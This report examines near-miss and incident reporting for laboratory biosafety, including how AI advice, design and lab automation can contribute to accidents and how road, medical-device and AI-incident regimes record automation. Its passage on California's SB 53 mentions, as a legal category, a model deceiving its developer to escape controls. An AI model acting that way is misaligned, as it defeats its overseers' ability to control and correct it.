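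Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stronger controls on pathogen research, asked NIH to make transparency and public involvement a "cornerstone" and to write the policy into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). Keeping near-miss reports confidential is in tension with the request for transparency. Legislation could help a confidential reporting system, because a law could bind agencies that NIH cannot.

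These groups all commented before the draft appeared in August, so they were responding to the general idea of reform, not to the centre.

### Would aviation's model work in laboratories?

Pilots have a strong personal reason to report to NASA, because a prompt report can spare them a certificate suspension. Most laboratory technicians have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so NIH cannot offer them the same protection. It can, however, promise their institutions not to use reports in its funding decisions, which would address the most common fear in Manheim's survey, loss of funding. The select-agent programme can offer more, because it has the power to suspend a laboratory's registration and could agree not to do so over a mistake that the laboratory reported itself. GAO's advice on limited immunity therefore suits CDC and APHIS, which run that programme, better than it suits NIH.

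Neither kind of promise protects a technician from being sacked, and half of the officers who saw disincentives named this as a concern. Aviation's waiver doesn't bind employers either, but a pilot can report without the employer knowing. Laboratories could offer the same protection by letting staff report directly. The Berlin department's experience suggests that people will report without a reward if they trust that nobody will punish them, at least when they can see their colleagues fixing the problem within weeks. A distant national centre would find it harder to earn that trust, especially if it only published research.

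Another objection is that laboratory reports are harder to anonymize because the field is much smaller than aviation. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year, so a single pilot is hard to identify. If a report describes a suit's air supply failing during work with Marburg virus in monkeys, specialists may quickly guess the laboratory, even with every name removed. The absence of BSL-4 officers from Manheim's work suggests that people in the smallest fields already worry about this.

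The centre could reduce the risk by publishing less than it stores. A warning about a suit's air hose need not mention the virus, the animal or the month, because the hose can fail in the same way during any experiment. The centre could also hold reports back until it had several similar ones, or let reporters veto publication, as the Berlin department did. But delaying a warning is dangerous if the hose is about to fail elsewhere, and researchers would need the details the centre removed to find out whether certain pathogens are involved in more near misses. For rare work at the highest containment level, the centre may have to issue warnings without publishing a database.

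Laboratories also answer to more authorities than pilots do. The FAA can offer pilots a meaningful waiver because it is the agency that would otherwise punish them. NIH's draft incident form has boxes for reports to CDC, the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency, the workplace-safety regulator OSHA, state or local health departments and the police. NIH's promise covers only NIH, so if a near miss involved a select agent, the draft would not stop CDC from using the report if CDC obtained a copy.

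The best remedy would be a law barring every federal agency from using the reports, which is one reason GAO addressed its main recommendation to Congress. Congress has not acted in sixteen years, so NIH probably should not wait for such a law. Agencies could sign agreements with each other, as the FAA and NASA did in 1975, but state regulators and private litigants could still ask for the records. The centre could protect reporters from those regulators and litigants too by destroying the original reports, as NASA does. The draft requires the centre to remove identities from its repository but sets no deadline and has no provision for the originals.

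NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) notes that people can already use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the incident reports that institutions send to NIH. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative group that regularly seeks government records, published a set of such reports whose first part runs to 1,184 pages. One covering email still shows the name, telephone number and email address of a biosafety officer at the Mayo Clinic, although the pager number is redacted. Those reports were mandatory, and nobody had promised the officer confidentiality, but a safety officer who has seen such a file may hesitate to send voluntary reports to NIH's new centre. The draft does not explain whether the Act would apply to the centre's files. NIH could settle the question in the final policy or in its contract with the centre's operator.

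The draft's rule on public posting would require an institution to publish a report of a minor mouse bite, while a report of a near miss could stay confidential. This gives institutions a reason to use the centre, but also a reason to describe a doubtful exposure as a near miss. If a technician finds a hole in a glove after handling a culture at BSL-2 but has no visible cut, one institution might treat this as a possible exposure and report it to its committee, while another might call it a near miss and report it only to the centre, or not at all. Either could argue that it had followed the rules, because the draft does not define "near miss".

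People who live near a laboratory could fairly object to a system that let the laboratory make that choice in private. NIH's exception for infections and environmental releases partly answers this objection, as aviation's does for accidents and crimes, but it leaves out exposures that make nobody ill. NIH could close that gap by stating that any suspected exposure must be reported to the institution's committee first, and that a report to the centre never replaces one the policy requires. The committee's decision and reasons would then be open to inspection, and the centre could keep the technician's account of how the glove tore.

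## How AI can take part in a laboratory accident and what current forms would show

AI's part in a laboratory accident is easier to miss than a physical cause such as a hole in a glove. A chatbot may give someone a wrong instruction, which that person copies into a printed protocol that a technician later follows. The person who files the report may not know that AI was involved.

### Five roles for AI

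| What AI does | An error that could cause harm | How AI could prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on a procedure | It recommends too weak a disinfectant, and live bacteria leave with the waste | It reminds a student to open the centrifuge rotor inside a cabinet |
| Designs a biological construct, such as an altered gene or microbe | The microbe behaves in a way nobody predicted, so staff handle it with too little protection | It designs a weakened strain that is safer to study |
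| Writes instructions for a robot | The robot puts more liquid in a plate than the plate can hold | It finds the mistake in a person's code before the robot moves |
| Runs experiments in a loop (a self-driving laboratory) | It raises the stirring speed to get a better result, and a vessel leaks | It does hazardous steps while people stay out of the room |
| Monitors equipment and people | Its camera misses an open door that staff trusted it to notice | It spots a missing glove or a misplaced tray |

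One of these errors becomes a near miss if someone notices it in time, which is more likely if people check the AI system's output before anything happens at the bench. A chatbot's advice has to pass through at least one person. In a self-driving laboratory, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it, software chooses the next experiment, turns it into instructions, runs it on automated equipment, analyses the results and starts again. If nobody reviews the instructions, the system could repeat a mistake many times overnight.

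Design errors are probably the hardest to connect with an accident, because months of other people's work may come between the design and the exposure. Most faulty designs should do no harm because they won't work. The more worrying ones work, but in unexpected ways. NIH's proposed review of novel organisms could catch some of these before the work starts. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistent boundaries around the riskiest AI capabilities. Biosafety committees therefore have little guidance on which AI-designed constructs need a closer look.

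### How good is the advice?

The best-known test of language models on laboratory safety, LabSafety Bench, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026 and measures how well models identify hazards and assess risks. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, highlights the LabSafety Bench paper's finding that letting a model look up relevant documents first can make its answers to laboratory safety questions worse. A laboratory that connects a chatbot to its safety manual therefore can't assume that the answers will improve.

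A newer test, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), gave more than 30 models 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, using pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models answered multiple-choice questions about each scene. In separate, more open questions, they had to spot the hazard, explain the danger and plan what the robot should do, which might mean stopping or refusing the task. The table gives the best open-question score for each of three major developers.

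| | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 73.2 | 51.2 |

Human scores fell by about five points when the questions were open rather than multiple-choice, while these models' scores fell by more than 20. Open questions are closer to real laboratory work, where nobody has a list of possible hazards to choose from.

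The scores are a weaker guide to accidents with pathogens. Sun and colleagues based their tasks on US workplace-safety rules and the international system of chemical warning labels, so a model could do well without knowing how long a disinfectant takes to kill *Salmonella*. Developers have since released much stronger models. A test of answers alone also cannot show whether a person would have followed bad advice or noticed the error.

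### What the trial with novices measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which researchers observed people acting on AI advice. Novices worked in a BSL-2 laboratory for eight weeks without instruction from staff. Of these, 77 had AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without it.

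The trial measured whether people completed each task, how far they got, how long they took and how many attempts they needed. Its outcomes did not include counts of spills, exposures or unsafe acts, so it cannot show whether AI made the novices more or less careful. Even with those counts, it would have been a poor test of infection risk, because everyone had safety training first and the materials were harmless or low-risk.

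Some of the results give indirect and mixed evidence about accidents. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so AI seems to have helped more people get as far as hands-on work. This gives some support to GovAI's argument that AI could lead to more accidents by increasing the amount of biological work. But people with AI who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the other group, which means less handling for each success.

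The models also frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to recognise a bad answer. In this trial, the usual result was a failed experiment, but bad answers about protective equipment or waste would matter more. Observers in a future trial could test whether such answers lead to safety lapses by recording every spill, missing glove and skipped step in both groups, then searching the chat logs for advice that led to them.

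### Failures in automated laboratories

The American and Canadian systems produce no official figures on accidents in automated or AI-assisted laboratories, because their forms have no category for such accidents. Some information comes from engineers, who mention failures when they explain why they built a safety tool.

At the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, robot arms move vials between instruments. The instrument that dispenses powders has a glass door that software opens and closes. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that this door has broken because a human programmer forgot the command to open it. The reported damage was to equipment. An AI system that writes robot code could leave out the same command, and if the vial held a live culture, it could spill.

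Another example is a mistake in published instructions. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) started with 11 supposedly correct programs for a common liquid-handling robot, taken from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library. Two of them reused a pipette tip where they should have taken a fresh one, which can carry material from one sample into another. Both ran without an error message, because the robot carries out valid code whether or not the biology makes sense. Anyone who copied them could have spoiled an experiment without knowing why.

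Neither case involved AI or a pathogen. They show the kinds of mistake that AI could repeat, but not how often it does. AI's absence from official accident figures is also weak evidence that it is safe. If an AI system had written the code that broke the door, a laboratory using a current form would probably have reported an equipment failure or a programming mistake. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* argues that self-driving laboratories need safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures as they take on a wider range of chemistry.

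### Software that checks the work

The Hein Lab's tool, RABIT, intercepts each command and stops the experiment if the command would break a rule, for example by sending a robot arm into an instrument with a closed door. Wattoo and colleagues asked a collaborator to plant errors in the code like those a careless programmer might make. RABIT caught every error that involved a door but at first missed a collision between two arms, because each arm used its own coordinate system. Wattoo and colleagues also warn that an emergency stop can create a new hazard, since someone could bump into an arm that is still holding a volatile substance. A robot that stopped halfway through work with a pathogen might leave open plates for a person to clear up.

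Setty and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that uses language models to look for biological mistakes in robot code. It gives a model the code and 22 rules, such as when to change a pipette tip. It scored 0.97 on 24 programs, where 1 means that it found every error and raised no false alarms. The score is high, but each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the result doesn't show that AEGIS would find a kind of mistake that nobody had listed. The rules also protect the experiment rather than the staff, so a biosafety officer would have to add others, such as a minimum volume of disinfectant.

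AEGIS also monitors the robot through a camera. In a live demonstration, it detected a missing pipette tip in all five trials. When the robot dispensed too little coloured dye, the standard setting detected the error in three out of five trials for each colour, and a more expensive setting detected it in all five. With water, the standard setting detected no errors and the more expensive setting detected one. Many disinfectants are as clear as water, so AEGIS might not detect that a robot had added too little of one to a flask of live bacteria. AEGIS took about 13 seconds to halt the robot, which is fast enough to save the rest of an experiment but too slow to prevent a splash.

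Other tools check the work before it begins. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, describes an AI system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goal into robot instructions and checks them for errors, but still needs an expert's supervision. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a simulation that would reject any run that exceeded a container's capacity or a maximum stirring speed. Such limits could prevent the vessel leak in the table of roles. They are one answer to what *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", the difference between writing fluent instructions and understanding their physical effects. However, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cautions that such limits cannot cover a hazard that the designers left out of their model. GovAI therefore also wants self-driving laboratories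 to have stop conditions that halt an experiment until someone reviews it.

Some tools only warn people. Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026), in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, pointed an ordinary webcam at a robot's work surface to check that an operator had put every tray and rack in the right place. In a routine run, the system identified 95 per cent of the items correctly, and most of its mistakes came from confusing two similar metal blocks. The system cannot stop the operator from starting the robot. If it often gives false warnings about a metal block, operators may learn to ignore its warnings, even when a tray really is missing.

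The people who build these monitors would benefit from near-miss reports too. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they need records of real setup mistakes to measure how often their system catches errors that matter. The same applies to cameras that look for fires, injured workers or missing protective equipment. Laboratories need to know how many hazards these cameras miss, because staff who trust them may stop looking for themselves.

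### An invented near miss

In an invented example, a researcher at a university that receives NIH funding has finished with a flask of ordinary *Salmonella* at BSL-2. The researcher asks a chatbot how long to leave the disinfectant in the flask. It answers two minutes, but the time on the product's label is ten. The researcher adds the disinfectant inside a safety cabinet, waits two minutes and seals the flask.

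The laboratory routinely tests its treated waste before throwing it away. A colleague, also working in the cabinet, spreads a drop of the waste on a plate of nutrient jelly, and bacteria have grown by the next morning. The colleague disinfects the flask again for ten minutes, and a second test finds nothing alive. Nobody has touched or inhaled the bacteria, and none have left the laboratory.

| | Form 3 | NIH's draft template | LINC, if the laboratory were in Canada |
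|---|---|---|---|
| Is it reportable? | No, because *Salmonella* is not a select agent and nothing escaped | Probably not, because there was no exposure or release at BSL-2 | No, because nobody was exposed and nothing left the building |
| What would make it reportable? | The flask holds *Francisella*, and someone opens it on the bench before the second treatment | The work is at BSL-3, or the biosafety committee's approval required ten minutes | Live liquid from the flask splashes onto the colleague's lips |
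| Closest tick-box | Failed decontamination | Inactivation or decontamination failure | Problem with a procedure |
| Where could AI appear? | "Other", the root-cause box or the timeline | The narrative or the root-cause text | The description of events, "other factors" or the closing notes |

The answer for NIH is only "probably not" because the template and the policy are hard to reconcile. In the template's introduction, NIH lists decontamination failures among the incidents institutions must report, but it also limits reporting to incidents that pose a significant risk to human health and refers readers to the policy for details. The policy's criteria would exclude most such failures at BSL-2 if nobody was exposed and nothing escaped. A safety officer might therefore report the flask after reading only the template, but not after checking the policy.

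If one of the changes in the table made the event reportable, the cause the laboratory entered would depend on its written procedure. If that procedure specified ten minutes, the researcher departed from it. The university would report a deviation to NIH, and a Canadian laboratory might tick the option for a procedure that staff ignored or didn't know about. Both answers would be accurate and would suggest retraining the researcher, but neither would show that a chatbot had supplied the wrong time.

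If the researcher had copied the chatbot's answer into the laboratory's written procedure months earlier, the university would report no deviation to NIH. A Canadian laboratory could at least tell LINC that the procedure was wrong. Other laboratories would not learn from either statement that the same chatbot might give them the same wrong time.

An investigator would also need to see the conversation, because the researcher may have forgotten to name the disinfectant, and two minutes may be right for a different product. In that case, the remedy might be to teach staff to give the chatbot more detail or to follow the label. The university could only describe the conversation to NIH, because the template does not allow attachments.

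In this example, the flask is sealed and everyone is well, so none of this would reach a regulator. The university could choose to report it to NIH's proposed near-miss centre, if it opens. Otherwise, the only record might be a line in the laboratory's waste log for a flask that failed its first test and passed its second.

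## How other sectors record automation and AI in incident reports

In the invented near miss, the laboratory's waste log shows that a flask failed its first test, but not that a chatbot supplied the disinfection time. Regulators in other sectors have had to decide when a report should mention an automated system. The American road-safety regulator requires people to record that the system was in use, whatever caused the accident, while medical-device rules and most of the new AI incident laws require a report only when someone suspects that the system did harm.

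### When a company must report a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make carmakers recall unsafe vehicles. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automation, because it had been learning of them late and from inconsistent sources. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

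The order covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4.

A crash on a public road is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the outcome meets one of these criteria:

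| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five calendar days of learning of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, or a vehicle towed away |
| Report by the 15th of the following month | Not required | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000; below that, only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

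"Engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice from May 2026, NHTSA explains that the 30-second window allows for the time needed to hand over control and for drivers confused about whether they or the car are in charge. Without the window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software gave up control two seconds before impact.

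The deadline runs from when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A crash can be reportable even when the automated system seems not to be at fault. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, in The Machine Record, reproduces a filing about a Waymo that was stopped at a red light in Atlanta in September 2026 when another car hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. Waymo had to report the crash because its system was engaged.

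### What the company enters

Companies enter the vehicle's make, model and year, the type of road, what the vehicle collided with, how it was moving beforehand, the worst alleged injury and whether the police are investigating. They also state how they learned of the crash and what data exist. For the automation, they enter the system's type and version, whether it was engaged, and whether the vehicle was inside the "operational design domain", the conditions the system was designed for. The report also includes a narrative. Companies don't have to decide whether the automation caused the crash before they file.

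NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep the version, the operational design domain and the narrative confidential. An outsider would most need those fields to judge what the automation contributed.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, describes the result for four fatal crashes in July 2026. Tesla marked each "Verified Engaged", meaning that data from the car confirmed that driver assistance was on, but withheld all three fields. Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, matched the remaining details to public accounts. One match was a crash in Maryland in which a Tesla turned left across a motorcycle's path and three people died. Police said the Tesla had failed to yield. If the match is right, the public can learn that the system was engaged, but not whether it made the turn, whether the driver overrode it or which version was running.

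Even an accurate entry can mislead. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla's safety claims, identifies five robotaxi crashes that Tesla reported as "verified engaged" although, according to the narratives, a person was driving the car remotely. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. The software may well have been engaged within the 30 seconds, so the entries may satisfy the order. But it would be wrong to count them as crashes that happened while the software was driving, and in two of the five reports the remote driver appears only in the narrative.

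### What the counts show

NHTSA expects about 3,704 driver-assistance crash reports a year and 5,425 crashes involving automated driving. It estimates that each report takes about two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers. That is a modest amount of work per crash, though it would be a greater burden for a laboratory with one safety officer than for a carmaker.

According to Lambert, Tesla's driver-assistance reports rose from 135 in March 2026 to 207 in May, 209 in June and a record 236 in July. The rate NHTSA expects for all manufacturers works out to about 309 reports a month, and Tesla's July figure would be about three quarters of that. Tesla's share was similar in the first figures NHTSA released, in 2022, which included 273 Teslas among 367 driver-assistance crashes (WHDH, *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts*).

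Automated-driving crash reports show most clearly that a system can be in use during an incident without being at fault. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 per cent of the crashes that occurred with the system engaged. Among cars and other light vehicles, the most common type was a rear-end collision between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and in 97 per cent of those, the other vehicle struck the automated one.

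| Rear-end crashes, by who was in control | Automated vehicle was hit | Automated vehicle hit the one ahead |
|---|---|---|
| System, with no safety driver in the vehicle | 256 | 6 |
| System, with a safety driver watching | 156 | 0 |
| Safety driver, after deliberately switching the system off | 15 | 6 |
| Safety driver, with the system not engaged | 8 | 0 |

The automated vehicle hit the one ahead in 6 of 418 crashes when the system was in control, and in 6 of 21 after a safety driver had taken over. The drivers may have made mistakes, or they may have taken over because the software had already brought them too close to the car in front. An investigator would need the narrative and the vehicle's data to tell which. But if NHTSA asked only about the moment of impact, it couldn't identify the crashes that a late handover might have caused.

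Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, had to filter the reports extensively before they could use them in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They first removed hundreds of redundant records from 2021 to 2024. They then discarded incidents in which the automation was not engaged, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police. Under the earlier versions of the order, scraping a vehicle's underside on the way into a car park had counted as a crash.

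Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives and coded them by hand for *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement. They found that the automated vehicles were unlikely to be the main contributors to their crashes. They also described hand coding as unsustainable as the number of reports grows. A broad trigger therefore moves the work of assigning causes from the company that files the report to whoever analyses it later, and that person needs a narrative good enough to do it.

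### Missing crashes and missing miles

Many cars with driver assistance cannot send crash data to their manufacturer. If the owner does not complain, or complains without mentioning that the system was on, the manufacturer may have nothing to report. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may know within minutes that an air bag has deployed. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that such a manufacturer may report more crashes simply because it has better data. When NHTSA first published the figures, it noted that transmitted data were the most frequently cited source of reports.

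Tesla's large share could therefore reflect better data, more cars on the road, heavier use of the system or more crashes per mile. The reports alone cannot separate these explanations. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order, but complained that the new version dropped some required reports and did too little about under-reporting. The problem would probably be worse in laboratories. A robot that logs every command leaves evidence of its part in an accident, but the safety officer would normally see no evidence of a chatbot used on a technician's phone.

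The order also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which allowed IIHS to estimate that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Vehicles without a safety driver accounted for 5 per cent of the automated-driving crashes from 2021 that Wiacek presented, but 89 per cent of those from the first half of 2025, so the counts from the two periods describe different activities. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Companies have sometimes recorded driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct these errors. Technicians will need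 very plain definitions of AI if trained engineers at carmakers confuse two categories that an international standard defines.

### Why near misses stay out

NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026, received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and kept it unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses or of collisions that automation prevented, because these reports would increase the burden on companies. It also declined to require companies to report total mileage on similar grounds, explaining that the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and was not designed for comparing companies.

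NHTSA's refusal is easier to defend for cars than for laboratories. Automatic systems brake and swerve so often that reports of every successful intervention could make the serious reports hard to find. NHTSA can also investigate crash reports that concern it, and it has found that minor collisions give it less to act on than severe ones. A laboratory has far fewer events, and its serious accidents are too rare to provide the same early warning.

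NHTSA's order names 106 companies and lasts until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The order is the best working example of a duty to record AI involvement, but it applies only after someone is hurt or something is damaged.

### Medical devices and patient-safety forms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report when they learn that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction, usually within 30 days, if it would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. This covers some near misses, because the malfunction need not have harmed anyone. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions.

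Each report has a code for the type of device and codes for what went wrong, such as a software problem. These codes were not designed to identify AI. A device type may include products with and without AI, and a software problem could be a frozen screen or a wrong prediction. Researchers have therefore searched for reports that mention products on the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices, then read the narratives.

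*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that contain AI. Of these, 108 (25 per cent) described a problem that might be related to AI, and another 148 (34 per cent) contained too little information to tell. Counting every report about a device that contains AI would therefore give about four times the number with a possible AI problem. The true number of AI problems could be well above 108 if the 148 unclear reports include more of them.

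An earlier analysis suggests that incident reports should cover the data going into a device and how people use it, as well as whether the algorithm failed. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Problems with the input data contributed to 82 per cent of them. Only 7 per cent arose from how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to cause harm. The chatbot's two-minute answer would be a problem with use if the researcher had not named the disinfectant.

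Patient-safety systems collect a wider range of events from hospital staff, including near misses. Version 2.0 of the US Common Formats for hospitals, a set of standard definitions and questions for voluntary reporting, groups health information technology with medical devices. England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service lets staff record that IT systems or software were involved. Neither category separates AI from other software, so a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot and a crash in an appointment system could be recorded under the same heading. An analyst would have to search the free text for mentions of AI, much as in Canada's laboratory reports.

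The incident with the flask of *Salmonella* would not belong in any of these systems. A general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the flask endangered laboratory staff, not a patient. An incident could belong in them if an AI-enabled instrument in a hospital laboratory misidentified a microbe and a doctor nearly prescribed the wrong drug as a result.

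### Reports about AI itself

Some newer systems collect incidents from any sector if AI was involved. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which lists 29 items that a report could contain, covering the harm, the people affected and the AI system. Governments and companies can adopt the framework voluntarily, so a laboratory cannot fulfil any legal duty by completing a report based on it.

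The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The near miss with the flask would be a hazard. The OECD's terms are therefore more useful for near misses than most of the laws, although someone must still connect the wrong time with the chatbot.

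The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, also accepts reports of "near harm". Anyone can submit an event, and editors decide whether to include it. They rely largely on news stories and other published accounts, so the collection is much better at preserving events that are already public than at finding ones a laboratory has kept to itself. A university could submit the flask incident only by giving up the confidentiality that makes people willing to describe near misses.

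Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

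A carmaker reports to NHTSA first and leaves the cause for later, whereas an AI provider in Europe has to form a view of the cause to know whether it must report at all. The provider of a chatbot might never get that far, because nobody would tell it about the flask. The flask incident would also fail the other tests, because nobody was harmed and advice about disinfectant is not among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that duty also applies only when there is harm.

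California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category can apply before anyone is hurt, so SB 53 does collect one kind of near miss, but an error such as a wrong disinfection time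 is far below its threshold.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Status | Would the flask qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Whoever adopts it | Harm linked to AI, or a hazard that could lead to it | Published in 2025; voluntary | Yes, as a hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Running; voluntary | Yes, if someone makes it public |
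| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm with a likely causal link to the system | Original start date 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |

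The two systems that would accept a report about the flask cannot require one, and both rely on someone suspecting that the chatbot contributed. Under a rule like NHTSA's, the researcher would only need to know that a chatbot had advised on the work. Such a rule would also produce many reports in which the chatbot was no more at fault than the Waymo at the red light, and their number would grow each year as AI use became routine.

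In laboratories, however, the duty to report would have to fall on someone other than the AI's developer. Tesla can confirm from its own data that its software was on when a car crashed. A chatbot's developer may have the conversation about disinfectant but cannot see the flask, and the safety officer who can examine the flask has no access to the conversation. Laboratory accidents also have no obvious equivalent of the 30-second window, because months can pass between a chatbot's answer and the accident.

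## What a question about AI on a laboratory form should ask

No government or standards body appears to have adopted a standard question about AI for laboratory incident forms. The questions proposed here therefore draw on crash reports, patient-safety systems and general templates for AI incidents, and nobody has yet tried them in a laboratory.

The nearest equivalent is in health care. From 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, gives clinicians credit in its payment scheme for an activity called "Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence". CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists it as one of three new activities in its *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet* (2025). To earn the credit, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, clinicians add a field for "AI-attributable events", including near misses,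 to their safety reporting system. That wording would work badly on a laboratory form because nobody can tell whether an event is attributable to AI until someone has investigated it. Medicare's definition is also too broad, since it covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, which could include a calculator.

### Seven questions for the reporter

| Item | Question | Possible answers |
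|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Did AI take part in planning, carrying out or monitoring the work in which the incident occurred? | Yes; no; unknown |
| Role | What did the AI system do? | Advised on a procedure; designed biological material; wrote instructions for equipment; chose or ran experiments; monitored equipment or people; other |
| Product | Which product and version was it, and when did someone use it? | Text, with each part marked known, estimated or unknown |
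| Use | What did people or equipment do with its output? | Followed it; changed it; ignored it; carried it out automatically; unknown |
| Check | Who checked the output beforehand, and against what? | Nobody; the user; another person; other software; unknown |
| Records | Does anyone still have the prompts, answers or logs? | Yes, and who holds them; some; no; unknown |
| Benefit | Did AI detect the incident or limit the harm? | Yes, and how; no; unknown |

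A reporter who answers "no" to the involvement question can skip the rest. If several AI systems were involved, the reporter fills in the other items for each one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling multiple systems this way in its template for AI incidents in general.

**Involvement.** The "unknown" option matters because people often use AI without realising it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), a study of a limited sample of hospital reports by Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, warns that staff may not know that a device contains AI, and that analysts can miss a case if the reporter doesn't name the product. Without "unknown", a technician who followed a printed protocol, not knowing whether AI helped write it, would probably tick "no". A note beside the box could tell reporters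 to ask whoever wrote the protocol before they answer "no".

The role options describe work rather than technology, so they should last longer than a list of AI methods. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if such a list had been drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

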